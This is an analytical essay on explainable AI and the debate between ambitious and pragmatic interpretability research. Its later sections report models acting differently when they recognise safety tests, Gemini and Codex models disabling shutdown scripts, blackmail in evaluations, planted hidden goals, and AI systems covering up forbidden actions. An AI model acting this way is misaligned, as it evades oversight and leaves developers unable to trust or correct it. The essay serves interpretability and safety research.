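The radiologists' gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4 was itself right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still helped after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this. But they found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's answers and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format, though this left out cases where its help mattered most. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes, but when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as without it (30.6%). Radiologists did much worse with a third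 format, which listed five possible diagnoses with reasons for each. With it, they accepted a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time.

Some experiments can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice, so $p$ was 1 and people's accuracy could rise only if they agreed with the AI more often.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews 13 studies of clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count ignores the studies' size and quality, but it gives a hospital no reason to assume that adding explanations will help.

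### Finding faults in a model

Developers want explanations for a different purpose, to find out whether a model is right for the wrong reasons. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls a feature a spurious cue if it occurs with the right answer in the training data without causing it. The snow behind the wolves in Zerilli's example was one. A network that relies on such a cue will pass any test that uses similar photographs but may fail on others.

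Grote describes a study of networks that identified Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these networks relied on text printed on the image, its edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A saliency map can reveal a mistake this obvious because anyone can tell that printed text isn't a symptom. Grote thinks the maps are much less useful for subtler faults. Each map covers a single image, and it shows which parts of the image influenced the network but not which features in those parts mattered. If a map highlights part of a lung, a radiologist may be unable to tell whether the network is relying on an unknown sign of disease or an accident of the training data.

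Mucsányi and colleagues also describe how to detect spurious cues by changing the inputs. A developer can replace the background of a photograph, delete the main object, or put a car in front of a background that usually appears with boats. If the answer changes with the background, the network relies on the background. This test is more reliable than a map because it measures what the network does. But like a regulator's tests with invented applications, it can reveal only the problems that somebody thinks to look for.

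The two methods therefore work best together, with an explanation suggesting a cue and a test confirming it. The results from the biased model above are a reason not to leave this job to the people who use a model. A developer can look through hundreds of maps at once with no other task, whereas those clinicians each saw three biased predictions among other cases and had patients to diagnose.

Some faults don't show up in the model. Grote mentions a network for detecting an eye disease that did better than specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Even someone who understood the network perfectly would have had to visit the hospital or try the network there to discover this.

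### Fairness

A person who can see how a model uses its inputs may still be unable to tell whether the model is fair. Harmless-looking features such as a name and an address can together stand in for a protected trait such as race, and Leblanc notes that there may be many such relationships nobody knows about. Reading the model shows exactly how it uses those features but not how they relate to the trait, so researchers mostly use statistics to establish fairness.

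Leblanc names three statistical criteria. For a lender, *independence* means that it approves the same share of applicants in each group. *Separation* means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so do people who wouldn't. *Sufficiency* means that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in each group, and so are refused ones. Suppose the lender's network, which grants loans only to people with both a steady income and a clean record, produces these results:

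| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Approved | 120 | 60 |
| Approved and would repay | 108 | 54 |
| Refused but would repay | 12 | 21 |

The network meets the third criterion because, in both groups, 90% of approved applicants and 15% of refused ones would repay. It fails independence because it approves 60% of Group 1 but only 30% of Group 2. It also fails separation, because it approves 90% of the people in Group 1 who would repay (108 of 120) but only 72% of those in Group 2 (54 of 75). In another town, the same network could meet a different criterion or none. Nobody could work out which criteria it meets from its four rows alone, because they contain neither the groups nor the repayments.

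The statistics are also incomplete, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid and can only estimate the last row of the table. The lender also has to decide which criterion matters, and understanding why the network refuses people can help. If it learns that most refusals in Group 2 come from missed payments during hospital stays, it has a reason to change the rule. It couldn't have learned this from the approval rates alone.

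Explanations can also conceal discrimination. Leblanc warns that most explanation methods are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and that the people who give explanations may have interests opposed to those of the people who receive them. Methods such as LIME alter an input many times and record the outputs, but many of the altered inputs look unlike real data. A dishonest lender could train a model to recognise these inputs and score them by income, while scoring real applicants by ethnic origin. Only income would then appear in the explanation. A regulator could still discover the discrimination by comparing the lender's actual decisions about similar applicants from different groups.

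### Other means to the same aims

Grote objects to opacity in medical models only where it interferes with a particular purpose, so he can compare other means of achieving each purpose. He considers transparency neither necessary nor sufficient for making sure that a model works on new patients. Developers could instead train the model on more varied data or remove misleading cues from the data they have. Both are difficult in medicine, because privacy rules limit data sharing and there are usually too many possible cues to remove.

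Testing the model where people will use it is a more practical substitute. Grote accepts much of London's case for judging models by clinical trials, but points out that their results generalize less well than those of drug trials. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, while a model may fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff use a different camera or label their data differently. A hospital therefore needs to check the model on its own patients and repeat the check when its equipment changes. Trials also do not settle Buijsman's question of when to trust a model about an individual case.

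Grote doubts that post hoc explanations fill this gap, partly because they add to doctors' mental load. He prefers networks with some interpretable parts, such as one that examines mammograms using a kind of case-based reasoning that radiologists also use. He recommends telling patients how well a model works instead of explaining its outputs, because they would struggle to interpret the explanations.

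Joint decisions can also improve if people and AI divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an image classifier that estimated how likely a person was to classify each image correctly, kept the images where its own confidence was higher, and passed the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another of their examples, people who edited an AI's summaries produced worse summaries than people who wrote their own. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a division of labour, so its evidence was thin. In the 2026 data, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the two (p = 0.031), though this analysis was exploratory too.

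For the lender, the main alternatives compare as follows:

| Aim | Alternative to understanding | What it can show or do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lending decisions | Randomised trial of officers with and without the network | Whether defaults and wrongful refusals fall | When to overrule a particular score |
| Reliable scores in a new town | Validation on local borrowers | How accurate the scores are there | Why they are worse, and what to repair |
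| Fair treatment | Audit of actual decisions | How groups differ in approvals and known defaults | Whether the reasons for the differences are acceptable |
| Correction of individual mistakes | Appeal to an officer who decides afresh | Whether this refusal was wrong | Mistakes that no applicant appeals against |

These alternatives are better than explanations at showing whether something is wrong but worse at showing why, which matters most to the developer repairing the network and the officer deciding an unusual application. Most experiments weren't designed to test whether current explanation methods answer "why" questions well enough to be worth the effort.

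### How to tell a failed explanation from useless understanding

When explanations don't improve decisions, people may have learned nothing about the model from them, or may have understood it better without making better decisions. Hardly any studies have collected the data needed to tell which happened. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviews 20 studies of medical imaging, only two of which showed explanations to clinicians. Neither checked whether the clinicians understood them.

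There may also have been little to gain from the explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how much useful information an explanation adds to what people already know from the task and the AI's prediction. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the explanations added so little that even an ideal reader could hardly have benefited. But in a task on detecting deceptive text, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

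An experiment that separated these possibilities could assign loan officers at random to four groups:

- officers who see only the recommendation
- officers who also see a real explanation
- officers who also see a placebo, which looks like an explanation but pairs the features with the wrong numbers
- officers who see only the recommendation, after practising with the network until they can predict its scores

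Researchers have already given doctors placebo explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), they shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases and didn't tell the doctors that the explanations were faulty.

The experimenters would first calculate whether the real explanation contains information that the officers lack. They would then test each officer's understanding by asking them to predict the network's scores for new applications, including some that the network gets wrong. Finally, the officers would decide on a separate set of past loans with known outcomes. Some recommendations would be right and others wrong, so that the experimenters could measure $a$ and $b$ separately.

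| Result, compared with the recommendation alone | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The real explanation improves neither understanding nor decisions | The explanation failed, and the usefulness of understanding remains open |
| The real explanation improves understanding but not decisions | This kind of understanding didn't help with this task |
| The real explanation improves both, and the placebo improves neither | Understanding probably helped |
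| The placebo improves decisions as much as the real explanation | Persuasion or closer attention probably caused the gain |
| Practice improves decisions, but the real explanation doesn't | Understanding is useful, but the explanation didn't supply enough of it |

The size of the effect on understanding matters too. Let $U_0$ and $U_1$ be the shares of officers who pass the prediction test without and with the explanation, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the two groups' accuracy in their decisions. If the explanation affects decisions only through understanding, and doesn't make anyone understand less, then the average benefit to the officers who pass because of it is

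$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{U_1 - U_0}$$

If the explanation raises the pass rate from 20% to 60% and accuracy from 75% to 77%, the benefit is 2/0.4 = 5 percentage points. But if the pass rate rises only from 20% to 22%, even a benefit of 10 points would raise the group's accuracy by 0.2 points. An experiment with 100 people in each group would almost certainly miss so small a difference. Since explanations often do little to help people predict a model, many of the null results above are weak evidence about the value of understanding.

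The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come closest to this design, because they measured both how well people predicted the model's output and how they used its advice. The results are some evidence that people can understand a model better without becoming better at overruling it when it is wrong.

The proposed experiment would have a similar problem, because the officers who practise would learn about lending as well as about the network. The officers in the other groups should therefore spend the same time on the same applications, without seeing the network's scores.

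## Full understanding or useful tools in research on neural networks

Even if understanding a model is only a means to safety, researchers might do best to study models as thoroughly as they can and find uses for the results later. Mechanistic interpretability researchers disagree about this. *Ambitious interpretability* aims to explain fully how a neural network works. *Pragmatic interpretability* also works with a network's internals, but its researchers choose and judge projects by their results on practical problems.

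The two sides disagree about whether understanding is a good target, in the sense that engineers might make it the goal of a year's project. Both hope to make advanced AI safer, so their dispute doesn't depend on whether understanding is valuable for its own sake.

### A safety test that the model recognised

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, takes its main example from a rival company, Anthropic. Before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the result didn't establish how it would behave when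 it didn't recognise a test.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Let $h(x)$ be the activations of one layer when the model reads the text $x$. Researchers can write two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

$$v = h(x_{\text{test}}) - h(x_{\text{real}})$$

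They then repeat the safety tests with $h - \alpha v$ in place of $h$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This pushes the activations towards those for a real situation. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of prompts. It only partly suppressed the recognition of tests, but the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

Google DeepMind's team concludes that researchers can do valuable work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. That seems right about the discovery that the 0% was misleading, but the meaning of the 8% is less clear. The vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, in which case subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers have to check for it. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but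 didn't make it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. Researchers could check by subtracting the same vector in ordinary conversations. If the model behaved worse there too, subtracting the vector would probably be doing more than hiding the test. A fuller account of how the model recognises tests would settle the question better.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Nobody can yet test the future models that the team is most concerned about. It therefore recommends a procedure for making progress with today's models:

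1. Explain how the work could help advanced AI turn out well.
2. Choose an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests.
3. Choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for this goal.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if these fail.
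5. Keep checking that success on the task would still be progress towards the goal.

The fourth step sometimes makes it unnecessary to look inside the model. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found signs that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and obey the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

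Written reasoning can be unfaithful, but here the researchers used it only to form a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt. Their explanation may not hold for every model, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

The team also allows projects that start from curiosity. It suggests exploring for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the findings. Lindsey, who works more loosely, considers objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during the research. The Sonnet 4.5 work, the best example of pragmatic interpretability, didn't begin with a proxy task. It began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a situation as real, and it led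 to a practical result.

Proxy tasks are also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to maximise it. If Lindsey's team had searched for whichever vector produced the most misaligned behaviour, the resulting rate would have provided little information about the model. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every carefully planned deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, describes this as the approach's main risk.

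### Sparse autoencoders

The team's belief in proxy tasks comes largely from its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. Researchers developed them to deal with *superposition*, a proposed explanation for why single neurons are often hard to interpret. According to this idea, a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept across several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

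Suppose two activations in a network have to represent three facts about a loan applicant. The network adds $(1, 0)$ for a steady income, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for a clean record and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for a guarantor. Someone who sees only that the first activation is $-0.5$ can't tell whether the applicant has a clean record or a guarantor.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that translates activations into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

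$$f = \max(0,\ Wh + b) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = Df + c$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to make both the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ and the sum of the features small. A small sum keeps the list of features sparse. In the example, a simple autoencoder could use the three directions above as the rows of $W$ and the columns of $D$, with $b$ and $c$ at zero. For an applicant with only a guarantor, it returns $(0, 0, 1)$, which is easy to read, and it rebuilds the activations exactly.

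For an applicant with both a steady income and a clean record, it returns $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. This identifies the right two facts, but the rebuilt activations are only half as large as the originals. A developer can ignore this error when checking which facts the network represents, but not when predicting the network's next calculation.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had this difficulty on a large scale. They designed autoencoders with lower reconstruction error for the same sparsity, but couldn't say how low the error had to be or what a given improvement made possible. Larger autoencoders also captured concepts that smaller ones had left out, so the smaller ones' error wasn't just noise.

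The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model had similarly poor results. Autoencoders didn't beat the simple steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 case either. They were much better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In one project, they revealed features that respond to people or things the model knows facts about. Steering with these features made a model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline questions it could have answered.

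The team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders. It still considers them useful for discovery, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. The evidence supports that decision better than it supports giving up on full understanding, because autoencoders are one way to divide a network into readable parts and another way might work better.

### The case for aiming at full understanding

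Defenders of ambitious interpretability give two main reasons for continuing. The first is that an account of a model's mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that fit its behaviour equally well. They compare this with fixing ordinary software. A programmer can add commands that print a few values, rerun the program and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger to watch each step and discover several false assumptions at once.

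The developer could tell the lender's networks $A$ and $B$ apart by trying an unusual input. A model that hides its aims whenever it recognises a test may be harder to tell apart from an honest one, because the two would give the same answers in every test the deceptive model recognises.

The second reason is that future models may differ greatly from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Subtracting one vector worked on Sonnet 4.5, but if a later model represents tests differently, the same procedure could leave its behaviour unchanged, and the researchers might mistake a score of 0% for good news. Google DeepMind's team replies that much of what mechanistic interpretability produces doesn't carry over to new models either, and that today's most capable models are the best available guide to the next ones.

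Defenders also argue that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can test a description of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with those the description predicts and measuring how much worse the model performs. They can test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Defenders think this shows there is plenty of progress left to measure. But the zero scores also show how far current methods are from a full account, and researchers can't use a test to compare techniques that all score zero on it.

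There has been clear progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers described a circuit that a small language model uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the description left out the network's other main type of layer. Researchers have since trained networks in which most connections are zero. For tasks of roughly similar difficulty, they found circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons, each of which a person can often understand in a day.

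The newer circuits also pass a slightly harder test. To disable a component, researchers usually replace its activation with an average. An average over sentences similar to the test sentence may still carry information that helps with the task. The sparse-circuit researchers averaged over the whole range of training text, which removes more of that information.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because these researchers built new networks to be readable, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing one. Neurons picked at random from the sparse networks are also generally harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Training a readable network from the start is closer to Rudin's proposal than to explaining a black box, and it has the same difficulty with the largest language models, since the method can't be scaled up to them. Its supporters first hope to build a readable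 model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Patterns they find there might then help them understand larger networks.

Critics object that nobody could hold a full account of a large model in their head. Supporters might answer that a person only needs to be able to work out the answer to any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it, which requires the full account. Supporters could settle for well-supported but uncertain answers, though critics then ask how this goal differs from the pragmatic one. Even this more modest goal is difficult, because when researchers disable one component of a network, others sometimes compensate, which makes the result misleading.

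This objection is a reason to doubt that researchers could ever reach full understanding. It doesn't show that they should stop aiming for it, since an aim can guide research even if nobody reaches it, as long as partial progress is useful. The same critics want some ambitious research to continue because it might produce new tools.

### Making models easier to debug

Neel Somani has proposed debuggability as the goal. This would require more than success on one task but less than a full understanding of the network. Programmers can repair large programs without understanding every line, but they have to trace a fault to its source, change that part, and know what else the change will affect.

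For example, the developer can trace the sudden jump in network $B$'s scores to the last term of its formula and replace that term with the smoother one from network $A$. The formula shows that the original four scores will stay the same and that an applicant with a steady income and no credit history will now score 65 instead of 55. The developer doesn't need to know why the lender gives 30 points for a clean record.

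An advantage of this goal is that people can check whether they have reached it by predicting the effects of a repair and then making the repair. In a large network, the hard part is showing that the repair has no other effects. The objection about hidden structure also applies here, but less strongly, because a developer can limit the claim to the kinds of input the model will receive.

### Searching for a goal that researchers have planted

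A practical task can test understanding. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. An audit like this has a known right answer, so researchers can use it to compare very different methods. For example, supporters of ambitious interpretability could try to find the goal with a circuit diagram, and pragmatists could try a clever prompt.

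Google DeepMind praises the experiment but points out that the dataset the auditors received included some of the documents used to plant the goal. These documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. With a real hidden goal, there might be no such documents to find.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) partly overcomes this weakness. The method uses two copies of the language model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an automated version of the audit, AI agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training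 data. The researchers also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

The training does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts the other model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. It concludes that such tools provide neither understanding nor reliable control, and that researchers who promise both will end up pursuing only better metrics.

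Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, and the descriptions became more informative during training. How much the remaining errors matter depends on the use. An auditor can treat a false description as a lead that came to nothing. In a system that monitors millions of conversations, the same error could cause a false alarm or a missed problem without anyone noticing the error.

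### Anthropic's change of priorities

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved towards the pragmatic side. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly been trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by dividing them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

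People may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the advice to start with simple methods, because the simple method that solved the Gemini case was reading the model's reasoning.

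Another reason is that investigators need to explain real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often have to work out what was happening inside a model when it acted. Interpretability is well suited to that, and they can't wait for a complete theory before using it.

The change also reflects how the two kinds of research have gone. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain, while translating activations into text is going well enough for Anthropic to use such tools in its monitors. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team's decision is good evidence of what a company needs within 18 months, though weaker as a guide to what researchers could achieve in 20 years.

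### Whether neurons are readable already

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had argued that full understanding may be much closer than people thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he thinks researchers gave up on single neurons too early. He helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, partly through a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. He now believes the neuron detected a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

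Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the same network had been easy to interpret. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He blames the earlier confusion on faulty design and weak tools rather than superposition.

For language models, he examines each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Neurons that seem to mix unrelated things often started with one idea and extended to related ones. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

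The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the figure only as a rough guide. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference.

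*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token, or piece of text, to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those subnetworks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish random text from passages that activated a neuron with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Earlier work also found that descriptions of features can score about as well for untrained models as for trained ones. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from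 the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable. The second test is better evidence because it concerns what the neuron does for the model.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the first of these tests to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needs, if its error may rise by 2.9%, falls as models grow. But the number of neurons rises. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. The number needed for each token therefore grows by a factor of about

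$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The rise was smaller in other families, and only 1.4-fold in one called Granite.

These numbers matter more to ambitious interpretability than the dispute over the 90%. Even if every neuron had a clear description, researchers would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them jointly produce one word, which is the difficulty Boge described.

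Other work supports Goodfire on single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking program and to questions about the Bible. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

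Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that single neurons probably aren't in superposition, but she expects something similar in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. If she is right, researchers could interpret the neurons directly but would still have to separate the signals that pass between them.

Several experts doubt that the essay changes much, according to *Media Monitor*. Christopher Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer and has held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership,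 The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but recalls why researchers began to study mechanisms. They wanted to explain harmful behaviour and to anticipate it in unexpected situations and future models. Accurate descriptions of neurons on ordinary text don't yet show that anyone can do this.

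Researchers can find out how useful neurons are by giving them the same practical tests as other methods. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports some early tests of this kind. Neurons were better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it. These modest but useful results suggest that studying a network's own parts is worthwhile for practical reasons, whether or not it leads to full understanding.

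### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about how much of a network researchers can feasibly understand. Google DeepMind thinks networks contain some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. On this view, researchers can get most of the practical benefit from understanding the clear structure and will find the rest very hard to understand. Cammarata expects most of the messy part to be understandable too. Experiments on larger models and whole circuits could settle some of the disagreement.

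The time available matters too, even for people who agree about tractability. Suppose full understanding would be worth 10 units of safety and has a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 40% chance within twenty, while the same effort spent on practical tools would reliably produce 2 units. If advanced AI arrives in five years, ambitious research is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit on average, so the tools are the better choice. If it arrives in twenty, ambitious research is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 units on average, which is better than the tools. Google DeepMind's team gives extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI is two to five years away, partly because the team's work could make the most difference in that case. The team adds that it would want frequent feedback even if it had twenty years.

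They also disagree about how to measure progress. The team wants to judge ambitious research, like all other research, by its results on practical tasks, while defenders of ambitious research want to judge it by how completely and accurately it describes a network. A commenter on the team's post argues that practical standards can discourage the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions a smaller example within AI, in which the discovery of induction heads (components that help a language model continue repeated patterns) later led to better designs for another type of model.

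Such cases show that understanding can have uses that nobody planned, as one would expect of a means to many ends. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember the discoveries that turned out to be useful and forget the others. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a practical goal, but argues that too many already do, and that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more by working on a practical problem.

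Both sides expect an explanation of a network to be not only convincing but also testable, by predicting, for example, what will happen when someone disables a circuit or changes a prompt. Google DeepMind's team would ask the same of researchers who want only scientific understanding and have no interest in safety.
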